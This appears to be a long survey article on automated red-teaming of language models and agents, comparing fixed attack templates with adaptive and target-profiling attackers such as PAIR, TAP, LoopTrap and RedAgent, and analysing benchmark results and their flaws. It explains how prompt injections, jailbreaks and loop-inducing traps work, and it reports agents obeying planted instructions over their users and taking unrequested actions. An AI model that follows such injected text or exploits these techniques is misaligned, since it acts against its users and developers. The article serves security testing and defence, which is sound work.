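# Automated red-teaming that profiles its target, compared with fixed attack templates

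## What it means to red-team a language model

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses before others do. The name goes back to the 1960s, when the United States military ran Cold War simulations to anticipate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). The practice then spread to computer security. The companies that build large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now red-team them before release.

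An automated test has up to three parts. The target is the model or agent under test. The attacker model is a language model that writes or selects the attacks. The judge, which may be a program, a classifier or another language model, decides whether an attack succeeded. The older practice uses no attacker model, and the tester sends every target the same list of prewritten texts. Some newer systems first send a few trial inputs to see how the target tends to react, then choose or write attacks to suit it. This extra step takes time and additional queries. Researchers have begun to measure whether it finds more weaknesses than a good fixed list, and whether findings about one model apply to others.

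Language model red-teaming has a short history, and most of the models in it are now obsolete. Early testers wrote their attacks by hand, and *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released 38,961 such attacks. Earlier that year, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one language model to test another. The attacker model produced half a million questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier marked more than 18,000 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive. Training the attacker to elicit offensive answers raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of its questions then contained the same word. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, October 2023) introduced PAIR, in which the attacker model reads the target's reply and revises its prompt. *Tree of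 Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, December 2023) extended PAIR into a branching search called TAP.

People still take part in red-teaming. In October 2026 the security company Gray Swan opened a contest with $300,000 in prizes for hijacking AI agents, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

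A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give a user content the developer's policy forbids, such as instructions for a crime. A prompt injection places instructions in a model's input so that the model follows them against the wishes of its user or developer. The output may be harmless, but the model has still failed by following instructions from the wrong source.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's paper on an attacker model, divides injections by how they enter. In a direct injection, a user tries to override the developer's instructions through a chat message. An indirect injection is contained in third-party material that an agent reads while it works, such as a web page, a document or tool output.

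Suppose a developer has told the assistant on a museum's website to discuss only the museum. A visitor who talks it into reciting a pancake recipe has carried out a direct injection. In an indirect injection, the instruction comes from material the model reads while doing a task. For example, somebody might add a sentence to the museum's page asking any AI reader to finish with a pancake recipe. If a user then asks a web-browsing agent for the museum's opening hours and it reports the hours followed by the recipe, the injection has worked. The user did nothing unusual and may never see the page. The same mechanism is dangerous if the added sentence asks for a bank transfer instead. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes a case of intermediate severity, in which a user asks for reviews of a dentist and a planted review leads the agent to book an appointment the user didn't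 want.

Such attacks are possible because language models work directly on text and have no formal way to separate instructions from data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AgentDojo*. Jailbreaks and injections still have to be designed differently. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Against Agent* that a jailbreak depends mainly on the harmful goal, while an injection has to fit both the attacker's goal and the user's task. A result about tailoring jailbreaks is therefore only weak evidence about tailoring injections.

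### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that can use tools to search the web, run code, or read and send mail. *ReAct* (2022) introduced the pattern that many agents follow. In each round, the agent reasons in writing about what to do next, calls a tool, observes what the tool returns, and decides whether to stop or continue. The museum agent reasons that it needs the page, opens it, reads the hours, decides that they answer the question, and replies. An indirect injection enters when the agent observes a tool's output, and the planted text then remains in the same context as the user's request.

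An attacker can also target an agent's decision to stop. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents make this decision. Some frameworks have the agent ask its own model whether the task is complete. Others treat a final answer, or the absence of further tool calls, as the sign. A few rely on an outside check such as a unit test or a person's approval, which is more robust but works only where somebody can verify the output. *LoopTrap* argues that in the great majority of production systems, the decision depends on the model's own reading of its context, which includes whatever the agent has just fetched. Planted text can therefore make finished work look unfinished. The attack may leave the agent's answer unaffected while increasing the computing bill. The natural measure of such an attack is step amplification, which is the number of steps an agent takes under attack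 divided by the number it takes without one.

### What the attacker can see

A tester with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and can calculate which changes to an input will push the output in a chosen direction. A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, call these open-box and closed-box access. Grey-box access lies in between. Wang and colleagues' system, PIMiner, has grey-box access during training, when the attacker can see the target agent's output at every step. In the final test, the attacker gets only the agent's last output and a signal of success or failure.

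These labels are used loosely. Wallace and colleagues call their attacker black-box, yet it sometimes sees the target's whole course of action, and often the probability the target gave each token (a word or piece of a word). That is arguably more than PIMiner's grey-box attacker gets. What the attacker saw and how many queries it could send are a better basis for comparing two systems.

### Success rates and benchmarks

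The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which an attack achieves its goal. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for a harmful behaviour *y*, a red-teaming method *g* and a target *f*:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here the method *g* produces the test cases *x*₁ to *x*ₙ (with *n* = *N*), *f*_T(*x*ᵢ) is the target's reply of *T* tokens, and *c* is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

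Testers seldom stop at one attempt, so many report ASR@k, the share of test cases in which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Wang and colleagues broke Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 6 of 21 test scenarios (28.6%) on the first attempt and in 9 (42.9%) within ten. If every attempt had an independent 28.6% chance of success, ten attempts would have broken about 97% of the scenarios. Evidently some scenarios break immediately while others resist repeated attempts. Success rates also depend on the denominator. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides successes by all attempts, so 8,648 successes in roughly 272,000 attempts give a rate of about 3%. Two figures labelled ASR may therefore not be comparable.

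Five benchmarks, or shared collections of test tasks, turn up repeatedly in this literature:

- AgentDojo, from Debenedetti and colleagues, runs agents in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking environments; its first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of combinations at over 900.
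- InjecAgent, from Zhan and colleagues, crosses 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases of indirect injection.
- IPI Arena, from Dziemian and colleagues, has 41 indirect-injection scenarios in tool use, coding and computer use, and grew out of a public contest that ran further rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).
- HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, lists 510 harmful behaviours that a model should refuse, and serves to test jailbreaks.
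- GAIA, from Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, poses 466 real-world questions that call for browsing and tools; it tests ability, not security, and Xu and colleagues use 60 of its tasks as the honest work they try to disrupt.

AgentDojo and IPI Arena also judge attacks differently. AgentDojo uses programs that inspect the simulated environment after the run to check, for example, whether a particular email was sent. It avoids using a language model as judge because a text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. Most IPI Arena scenarios combine a program that checks the agent's actions with a language model that scores its final reply, because an attack there must also stay hidden from the user.

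### Four ways to obtain an attack

The easiest way to red-team a language model is to send every target the same fixed template, an attack text with a slot for the goal. InjecAgent's stronger setting puts one standard sentence in front of all 62 attacker instructions. A template needs as little as one query per case, and anyone can repeat the test exactly.

A tester can also run a new search for each case, and the basic method for this is PAIR. The attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and the judge scores the result. If the attempt fails, the attacker model receives the prompt, reply and score and tries again. The attacker keeps the whole history, while the target sees only the current prompt. Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel, each at most three rounds long, so each harmful behaviour took at most 90 queries. The white-box method they compared it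 with used about 256,000.

TAP turns the chain into a tree. In each round, the attacker model writes several variants, and an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target. The target answers the rest, and only the best-scoring prompts go on to the next round. Mehrotra and colleagues tested the effect of removing each change, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, it stayed within 12 points of the full method, but the search needed nearly twice as many queries.

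Neither PAIR nor TAP carries anything over from one case to the next, so an attacker that finds a weakness in one case has to find it again in another. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between search-based and trained attackers to this.

When an attacker model is trained, what it learns is stored in its weights. The model attacks one or more targets, often tens of thousands of times, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, makes successful kinds of attack more likely. OpenAI trained GPT-Red this way against a varied population of defending models that were also learning to resist.

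The remaining way is to profile the target first. LoopTrap sends an agent a small number of probing tasks, scores its reactions on four dimensions, including deference to authority, and picks the attack strategy that the scores favour. A search also gathers information about its target, but only through failed attacks on the current case. A profile is ready before the first attack and can be reused for every later case against the same target. Ordinary security testing follows a similar order. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from the security foundation OWASP, lists eight phases, with reconnaissance right after planning and before any attempt at exploitation.

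Real systems mix these methods. GPT-Red is a trained attacker that also searches, testing drafts on the target before it submits one. LoopTrap profiles its target, tries several candidate attacks, revises the failures and stores the successes for reuse. PIMiner keeps a library of strategies with notes on which models each one suits, selects up to three for each case, and then searches for up to ten rounds. Wang and colleagues put it in a separate category, "agent-based", alongside static, search-based and reinforcement-learning methods. Mixing methods makes it hard to tell which part of a system produced a result. When LoopTrap beats a template, the cause may be the profile, the revisions or the larger number of tries, and separating them requires an experiment that removes one part at a time.

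## Fixed attack templates: how they work and what they can show

In a template test, the tester fills the template's slot with the goal for each case, places the finished text where the target will read it, and runs the target once. The tester then averages the judge's verdicts across cases. Unlike adaptive methods, a template test never uses the target's replies to decide what to send next.

InjecAgent comes close to this bare procedure. Each user request has a prewritten tool response, such as a product review or a shared note, with a placeholder in one field for the attacker's instruction. The test starts as if the agent had already called the right tool. The agent receives the altered response, and the attack succeeds if it then calls the attacker's tool. When the goal is to steal data, GPT-4 simulates that tool's output, and the agent must also send the data out. Zhan and colleagues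 leave garbled responses out of their main score because they show neither resistance nor weakness.

The benchmark's stronger setting, which puts one standard sentence in front of each attack, raised the success rate against an agent built on GPT-4 from 23.6% to 47.0%. Against Claude 2, the same sentence lowered the rate from 11.4% to 3.4%. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the well-known wording made Claude 2 more likely to detect the attack.

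AgentDojo runs the agent through the whole task. Its placeholders for injected text are where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* notes that the injected text appears inside realistic content rather than simply at the end of a tool's response. In the default template, the attacker claims that their task has to come before the user's. Debenedetti and colleagues compared this template with three other phrasings on GPT-4o and found it clearly the strongest, though choosing the best of the four for each case raised success by another 10%.

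The attack's success also depended on the names in its text. A neutral version worked in 45.8% of cases, and a version with the correct names for both user and model worked in 47.7%. Addressing GPT-4o by another model's name cut success to 23.7%, and using the wrong user's name reduced it by about as much. A tester who reuses a template on another model without checking such details may overestimate that model's robustness.

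### Scanners

A scanner packages many such tests into one tool. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, describe an open-source scanner modelled on the programs that security teams use to look for open services on a network. It has four kinds of component:

- Generators connect the scanner to the target, which may be a bare model or a complete application.
- Probes send the prompts, up to thousands in a run, and each probe aims at one kind of failure.
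- Detectors judge the replies.
- Buffs alter the prompts on the way, for instance by paraphrasing or encoding them.

The scanner then ranks the probes by how often they succeeded and logs every exchange that counted as a failure. According to the project's page, *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, it now has more than 190 probes, covering jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leakage, misinformation and other weaknesses.

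Garak's detectors are a weak point. Some search the reply for specific words, so they recognise only the failures they were written for, while others are trained classifiers. Derczynski and colleagues concede that the accuracy of both kinds is hard to establish, because the wording of failures varies with each new model. They also consider it pointless to treat garak's results as a benchmark, since users configure each run differently.

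Besides fixed templates, garak has a probe in which a small attacker model converses with the target and tries to draw out toxic replies. Its developers added it because they thought that a set plan made an audit brittle. The probe succeeded at least occasionally against all seven models they tried.

### What templates do well

The low cost of templates matters most to teams with few resources. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) addresses a team that has just released an internal chatbot and wants to test it on hardware it already owns. Without a template scan, such a team might not test the chatbot at all.

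Templates also make targets easier to compare because every target receives the same input. A difference in scores then reflects the targets and some sampling noise. An adaptive attacker adds more noise because it follows a different path each time. Because fixed templates don't change, a developer can also rerun them after every update and notice when an attack that used to fail starts working again.

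The strongest argument for fixed templates is that one working attack, however crude, is enough to show that a system is exposed. Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) began with fixed templates for this reason in *JevBreak*, a study of decision models. These models choose from a list of permitted answers and return a probability for each. Companies use them to route complaints or to decide whether a password found in public code is real. An attacker who can add text to the evidence may be able to choose the model's answer.

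Birur and colleagues tested seven models on 240 records from 16 tasks. Each wrong answer to each record was a separate goal, which made 990 goals per model. They wrote three families of template. The first commands the model to choose the goal's wrong answer, the second adds a fabricated record that the answer already has approval, and the third imitates the output of the decision system. Each family came in plain text, in base64 encoding, and with invisible characters between the letters, which made nine templates. Each attempt used one call.

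They then ran an adaptive search, the Slot Attack, on the same goals. An attacker model wrote text to suit each record, and the search combined and revised the pieces using the probabilities the target returned, with a limit of 256 calls. The success rates below count only records that the target answered correctly without an attack.

| Model | Correct without attack | Nine templates, mean success | Adaptive search, success |
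|---|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.14 | 99.2% | 6.3% | 31.6% |
| JEV 1.13 | 98.3% | 7.5% | 36.6% |
| strands-2B | 90.4% | 8.8% | 57.3% |
| decider-4b | 90.8% | 9.9% | 78.9% |
| clef | 95.4% | 16.1% | 69.1% |
| gpt-6-luna | 95.0% | 20.9% | 88.2% |
| GLiNER2.5 | 65.0% | 33.1% | 99.4% |

The fixed templates were enough to show how vulnerable a model was to attack. Gpt-6-luna, an OpenAI model, answered 95.0% of the records correctly without an attack, but only 6.7% stayed correct when an attacker could try every wrong answer with the templates. The templates and the search ranked the models in the same order, except that decider-4b and clef swapped places. Both methods put the newer version of JEV slightly ahead of the older one. A team deciding which model to buy, or checking whether an update had made things worse, would have learned most of what it wanted to know from the templates.

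The template scores were a poor guide to how vulnerable the models were. The search succeeded between 3.0 and 8.0 times as often as the average template, and this ratio varied too much between models to correct the template scores by a constant. Part of the gap comes from the search's extra queries, but the search also tailored its text and used the returned probabilities. Birur and colleagues acknowledge these three differences and ran no experiment to separate their effects. The search was also inexpensive. A successful attack took a median of 17 to 72 calls, depending on the model, and the whole search against all seven models cost $32.27. Attacking full agents would cost more, because each attempt means running a complete task.

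### Why a low score can mislead

Published templates are available to the people who build models and defences. Zhan and colleagues call their own fixed sentence a point-in-time approach, because developers can easily filter it out. Developers can also train on published templates without meaning to. Derczynski and colleagues point out that prompt collections on the web can end up in training data, after which scores improve while the collection becomes less and less representative of real attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues expected this problem and designed AgentDojo for researchers to add new attacks, but many papers still report results on its default template.

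A fixed set of templates also provides no information about techniques it leaves out. In *JevBreak*, the plain command succeeded 1.2% of the time on gpt-6-luna, while the same command with a fabricated approval succeeded 68.2% of the time. Birur and colleagues note that a test using only direct commands would have made this model and both versions of JEV look almost immune. They suggest that developers have taught such models to distrust orders in the evidence but not false statements about what someone has already decided. This explanation fits the data, though they don't claim to have shown it.

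Benchmarks for agents have similar gaps. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that the benchmarks researchers usually use to evaluate defences contain only two to four of the six classes in a recent taxonomy of injection techniques. Measuring technique coverage can reveal such gaps. The US standards agency NIST concludes that security evaluations have to keep changing, since real attackers tailor their methods to particular targets and defences.

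An attack's success rate is sometimes low because the agent is incompetent. Debenedetti and colleagues found that weaker models often accepted the injected instruction but then failed to carry it out. A defence can also lower the success rate by making the agent less useful, so the rate should be reported with a measure of how much ordinary work the agent still completes.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

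The most thorough demonstration that low scores can mislead comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They took 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success near zero, and attacked each with whichever of their methods they thought most likely to work. The defences fall into four groups:

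- Prompting defences add instructions or markers that remind the model which text to obey (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO).
- Training defences teach the model to resist example attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign).
- Filters put a separate detector around the model (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor).
- Secret-knowledge defences rely on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about (Data Sentinel, MELON).

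The attackers had ample resources. Against most of the injection defences, a search attack could query the target up to 800 times for each of 80 AgentDojo cases. One language model read earlier attempts and the target's responses, then wrote new variants, which another model scored from 1 to 10. The reinforcement-learning attack ran 32 sessions of five rounds for each case, and its attacker model received the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence. More than 500 people also took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

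Most defences failed against the search. Attack success against MetaSecAlign, reported as 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, reached 96%. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, it rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed in every HarmBench case. PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate among the filters, 71% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with the filter, compared with 74% without it.

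Nasr and colleagues tested both Llama 3.3 70B and MetaSecAlign, a version of that model trained to resist template attacks. The training cut the success rate of AgentDojo's default template from 35% to 5%, but that of the search only from 100% to 96%, although the median number of queries before the first success rose from 14 to 37. The template score therefore greatly overstated the protection against an attacker who could make a modest number of queries.

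The search fell short of the headline 90% on GPT-5 Mini, the most resistant model, where it broke between 47% and 81% of cases, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences and warn against ranking the defences by these numbers. The comparison also favours the search, because a template gets one attempt while the search counts as successful if any of up to 800 attempts works. The results therefore don't separate the effect of adapting from the effect of persistence. The median number of queries ranged from 13 to 110, which suggests that persistence alone doesn't explain the difference.

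Nasr and colleagues defend the large budgets by saying they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. They argue that a defence offers no real security if a day of rented computing can break it. Effort matters more than they suggest to a company that worries mainly about casual attackers, though they accept that filters have some value against unsophisticated attacks. Other experiments support their main finding. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested eight injection defences and got past all of them, with success rates consistently above 50%.

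### A lower bound

A successful template proves that the target is vulnerable in that case. A failed one leaves open whether another text would have worked. Let *s*ᵢ(*a*) be 1 if attack *a* succeeds in case *i* and 0 if it fails, let *T* be the template set and let *A* be all the attacks a capable attacker might try, including those in *T*. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{a\in T}s_i(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{a\in A}s_i(a)$$

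The share of cases that at least one template breaks (the left side) can only understate the share that somebody could break (the right side). Damianakis and Psounis similarly argue that a test will overstate a target's robustness if it omits the class of technique to which the target is weakest.

Many papers report the average over templates, which is an even looser lower bound because every weak template added to the set lowers the average. In *JevBreak*, the 20.9% for gpt-6-luna is an average over encodings that mostly failed, and the best template against it succeeded more than three times as often. The bound also holds only if the judge is right, which a keyword detector may not be, and only for the cases tested.

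Adaptive attacks also give only a lower bound on a target's vulnerability, though a higher one than fixed templates give. Nasr and colleagues compared an automated search with human attackers on the same 29 AgentDojo scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

A template score of zero is the least informative, because it can't rank the targets that share it. Nasr and colleagues tried AgentDojo's default template on 32 combinations of model and defence, including models with no added defence, and it scored 0% on 12 of them. On those 12, the search succeeded in 47% to 89% of cases.

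## Measuring a target's behavioural tendencies

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) misled agents into repetitive or irrelevant actions. LoopTrap, published in May 2026, profiles an agent in eight short trial runs before it tries to keep the agent working past the end of its task. Its developers wanted to know whether agents built on different models keep going for different reasons.

### The study behind the profile

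Before building LoopTrap, its developers wrote ten static strategies with one template each. Three distort the agent's sense of progress, for example by changing what counts as finished. Three exploit biases known from human psychology, such as deference to authority and reluctance to abandon work already begun. Two complicate the task so that every check seems to require another. The last two offer praise or an invented score.

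The developers placed these texts in the material that an agent's tools return. They tested all ten on 60 GAIA tasks with each of eight models, for 600 combinations per model. Every agent followed the ReAct pattern and used simulated tools, so the study doesn't show how well the texts would work on a live web page. Step amplification averaged 2.33×, and token use grew even more.

| Model | Average step amplification | Most effective strategy | Least effective strategy |
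|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.50× | Positive reinforcement, 4.13× | Gamification, 3.08× |
| Grok-4 | 3.36× | Positive reinforcement, 4.37× | Incremental milestone, 2.11× |
| GPT-4o | 3.08× | Expanding horizon, 4.57× | Dependency chain, 2.34× |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.08× | Positive reinforcement, 2.45× | Social proof, 1.82× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.95× | Sunk cost, 2.74× | Incremental milestone, 1.35× |
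| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.74× | Expanding horizon, 2.34× | Dependency chain, 1.21× |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1.73× | Authority override, 2.80× | Dependency chain, 0.89× |
| GLM-5 | 1.31× | Authority override, 1.72× | Dependency chain, 1.00× |

No strategy was the most effective on every model. The contrast between strategies was sharpest for Kimi-K2-Thinking, which took nearly three times its usual number of steps under authority override but finished slightly early under three of the other strategies. One passage in the developers' commentary calls GPT-4o the most susceptible model and Gemini-3-Pro the most resistant, but in the full results GPT-4o-mini is the most susceptible and GLM-5 the most resistant.

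Of the ten templates, positive reinforcement had the highest average across the eight models, at 2.71×. A tester who knew in advance which template worked best on each model would have averaged 3.14×, about 16% more. Any larger gain would have to come from matching the template to the task as well, or from writing better text.

The effects varied widely by task. Authority override multiplied the number of steps by 3.58 on technology questions but only 1.68 on mathematics. Positive reinforcement multiplied it by 3.71 on history but only 1.68 on science. The developers attribute this to agents being able to verify that a calculation is complete, whereas a historical question can always be researched further. Each category had only eight to ten tasks, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

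### Four tendencies

The ten strategies describe what an attacker writes. To predict which will work on a given agent, the developers proposed four dimensions to describe why the agent complies.

| Dimension | What the agent tends to do | Strategies that exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Phase compliance | Adopt a staged plan that somebody else supplies | Expanding horizon, incremental milestone |
| Authority compliance | Obey text that looks official or invokes expert norms | Authority override, social proof |
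| Recursive susceptibility | Check its own checks, or follow circular requirements | Recursive decomposition, dependency chain |
| Verification tendency | Go on validating and refining before it stops | Diminishing returns, sunk cost, positive reinforcement, gamification |

The verification dimension shows why these categories describe the target rather than the attack. Its four strategies read very differently. One suggests that the work is almost complete, one appeals to the effort already spent, one praises the agent, and one gives it a mediocre score. According to the developers, all four work on an agent that tends to keep improving its answer.

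The results seem to fit this grouping well. The four verification strategies were the four most effective against Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 2.40× to 2.74×, and none of the other six exceeded 1.68×. The two authority strategies came first and second against Kimi-K2-Thinking.

The fit is suspiciously good, however. Of the ten strategies, all but positive reinforcement stay in nearly fixed proportion to the others in their dimension. For all eight models, the amplification from social proof is 87% of that from authority override, and the two phase strategies keep a ratio of about 84%. With the spread that the developers report, separate averages over 60 tasks would normally vary relative to each other by a few per cent by chance. The developers don't explain the regularity. The numbers don't look like independent measurements, so they are weak evidence that the four dimensions exist.

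The developers acknowledge that other models may have tendencies outside their four dimensions. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) suggests a possible fifth. That study planted false material in agents' search results and examined the records of their behaviour. Claude 3.5 noticed anomalies, fell back on its prior knowledge and looped little. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 treated invented sources as authoritative and looped more. DeepSeek-V3 was uncertain about what it found but looped the most, because it kept following one reference to the next. The study concludes that this habit determined how deep an agent went, regardless of how sceptical it was. These results support LoopTrap's premise that models respond to traps in different ways, but the study categorises the responses differently.

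### Eight runs in place of 600

Running 600 combinations on every new target would be impractical, so LoopTrap uses one probe for each of the four dimensions. Each probe pairs a trivial factual question, which an agent should answer in a step or two, with an injection aimed at that dimension. LoopTrap runs the agent on the question alone and then again with the injection in the retrieved material, for a total of eight runs. The question is trivial so that any additional steps come from the injection and not from the difficulty of the task.

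The score for a dimension *d* is

$$s(d)=\min\!\left(\frac{T_{\text{injected}}(d)\,/\,T_{\text{clean}}(d)}{5},\;1\right)$$

where *T* is the number of steps in each run. An agent that takes at least five times as many steps with the injection gets the maximum score of 1.

The developers work through one case, the recursion probe on GPT-4o. In the clean run, the agent searched once and answered, which took two steps. In the injected run, it found the same answer at once, then looked for confirmation, examined how the source had made its measurements, and checked those methods too. It finished after eight steps with its answer unchanged. The step ratio is 8/2 = 4, which is divided by 5 to give a score of 0.8.

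With a two-step clean run, each extra step in the injected run adds 0.1 to the score. A one-step change in the clean run has a larger effect. The same eight injected steps would have given 0.53 if the clean run had taken three steps, and the maximum score if it had taken one. Language-model agents don't always take the same number of steps on the same question, and the procedure calls for only one run of each kind, so a chance result at this stage affects every later attack on that agent.

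An agent that ignores the injection takes the same number of steps in both runs and scores 0.2. A score of 0.25 therefore means almost no reaction, although it might look like a quarter of the maximum.

To turn the profile into a ranking, LoopTrap gives each strategy *P*ₖ the average score of the dimensions it exploits, a set written as *D*ₖ:

$$\pi(P_k)=\frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{d\in D_k}s(d)$$

GPT-4o's complete profile was 0.80 for recursion, 0.60 for authority, 0.55 for verification and 0.45 for phase compliance. Authority override exploits only the authority dimension, so it receives 0.60. The developers describe recursive decomposition inconsistently. In one passage it exploits only recursion, which gives 0.80, and in another it also exploits verification, which gives 0.68. Both scores are higher than authority override's.

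When each strategy belongs to a single dimension, ten strategies share only four possible scores, so the profile ranks some of them equally, such as using praise and using an invented score. LoopTrap combines this initial ranking with a running record of which strategies have worked.

Two of GPT-4o's scores, 0.45 and 0.55, don't fit the procedure as the developers describe it. A single pair of runs with one or two clean steps can produce only multiples of 0.2 or 0.1. Either the agent needed more steps than expected for a trivial question, or the developers averaged several runs without saying so.

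### Are the profiles stable?

LoopTrap describes the profiles as stable tendencies of each model that hold across tasks, but the published results don't establish this. Each model has one profile that pools all 60 tasks, so nobody can compare its profile on history questions with its profile on mathematics. The large differences between task types give some reason for doubt. They also raise a question about the probes, which use simple facts that an agent can easily check, because the study found agents hardest to delay on tasks of this kind.

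To test stability across agent frameworks, the developers repeated the LoopTrap attacks in two others, LangGraph and LangChain, with the same models and tasks, and reported the results in an appendix. They compared each model's overall step amplification rather than its scores on the four dimensions. A model could be equally easy to delay in both frameworks and still respond to different strategies in each.

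The eight-run profile is a substitute for the 600-combination study, but the two are calculated differently. The study's score for a dimension is the proportion of its strategies that pushed step amplification above 2×, while the short profile measures the size of the reaction to one probe. The developers publish no systematic check that the methods agree, and the two profiles they give for GPT-4o conflict.

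| Dimension | GPT-4o, eight-run score | GPT-4o, study score | Average amplification by the dimension's strategies in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive susceptibility | 0.80 | 0.36 | 2.4× |
| Authority compliance | 0.60 | 0.38 | 2.8× |
| Verification tendency | 0.55 | 0.31 | 3.0× |
| Phase compliance | 0.45 | 0.82 | 4.2× |

The short profile ranks the dimensions in the reverse order of how well their strategies worked on GPT-4o. It would direct a tester first to the recursion strategies, which were the two least effective of the ten, and last to the phase strategies, which were the two most effective. LoopTrap seems to have recovered from this poor start, since phase strategies made up 45% of its successful attacks on GPT-4o and recursion strategies only 9%. This is the only direct comparison available, and it counts against the short profile, but a result from one model isn't enough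 to conclude that the profile fails in general.

The study's own published profiles also don't match its stated rule. All ten strategies exceeded 2× on GPT-4o, so it should score 1 on every dimension, but its published scores run from 0.31 to 0.82. No strategy reached 2× on GLM-5, so it should score 0 throughout, but its published scores lie between 0.40 and 0.55. The developers may have counted individual tasks instead of averages over tasks, but this wouldn't explain GLM-5's 0.45 for recursion. The two recursion strategies averaged 1.07× and 1.00× on that model with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so hardly any task can have reached 2×, and the published profiles must come from some other calculation.

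The text and the table of profiles also give different scores for Kimi-K2-Thinking. The text gives 0.98 for authority compliance and 0.85 for verification tendency, both described as the highest of any model, while the table gives 0.84 and 0.45. Authority is the model's greatest weakness either way, but in the table its verification tendency is only middling, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest at 0.82.

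Differences between models are much easier to establish than stable profiles. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* found that persuasive injections diverted web agents from 25% of tasks on average across six frontier models, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. But small changes to the interface or the context had large effects, so a measurement from one setting may not hold in another. An imperfect profile could still help an attacker a little, as removing the profile reduced LoopTrap's average success rate by 4.6 points.

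### Profiles of an application

In other red-teaming systems, a "profile" is a description of what the target does. An early example is *RedAgent* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a jailbreaking system built from several cooperating language models. RedAgent first chats with an application to learn its purpose, its scope and whether it can use external tools. It then chooses a harmful goal to match, such as getting a coding assistant to write malware.

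RedAgent is based on the idea that an application is most vulnerable to requests that resemble its speciality. In the developers' main example, a mathematics assistant refused a general jailbreak but answered when the same request was disguised as a mathematics task. The developers tested RedAgent on 60 popular custom versions of ChatGPT and reported finding 60 severe vulnerabilities, using about two queries for each. Because RedAgent chose the goals itself, this result isn't comparable with a success rate on a fixed list such as HarmBench.

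RedAgent's results on general-purpose models provide no evidence about profiling. For those tests, Xu, Zhang and colleagues took each goal from a set of 50 instead of having the profiling stage write it. They report success rates above 90%, which reflect the rest of the system, including its memory of earlier attacks.

The same experiments give some evidence on whether models have distinct weaknesses. The developers counted which strategies appeared in successful jailbreaks of each model. Misrepresentation was the most common on most models, accounting for 58.7% of the successes against a version of GPT-4 and 37.2% against Gemini-Pro. The models differed more in the other strategies. For example, false information appeared more often in successes against GPT-4, and encouragement in those against the open model Vicuna. These counts are only a rough guide to susceptibility. RedAgent is more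 likely to reuse strategies that have worked before, so an early success raises a strategy's later count, and a strategy it seldom tries will have a low count however well it might work.

Commercial products collect similar background information. Palo Alto Networks' *Advanced Target Profiling for Context-Aware AI Red Teaming* describes a feature of the security company's testing service that records a system's industry, use case, competitors, base model and architecture. The customer can supply some of this, and an automated agent questions the system to discover more, including its rate limits, guardrails and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The profile keeps the customer's information separate from the agent's findings, according to the company's *New Features* (2026), which lists the feature under February 2026. This separation is useful because a chatbot can be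 wrong about its own configuration.

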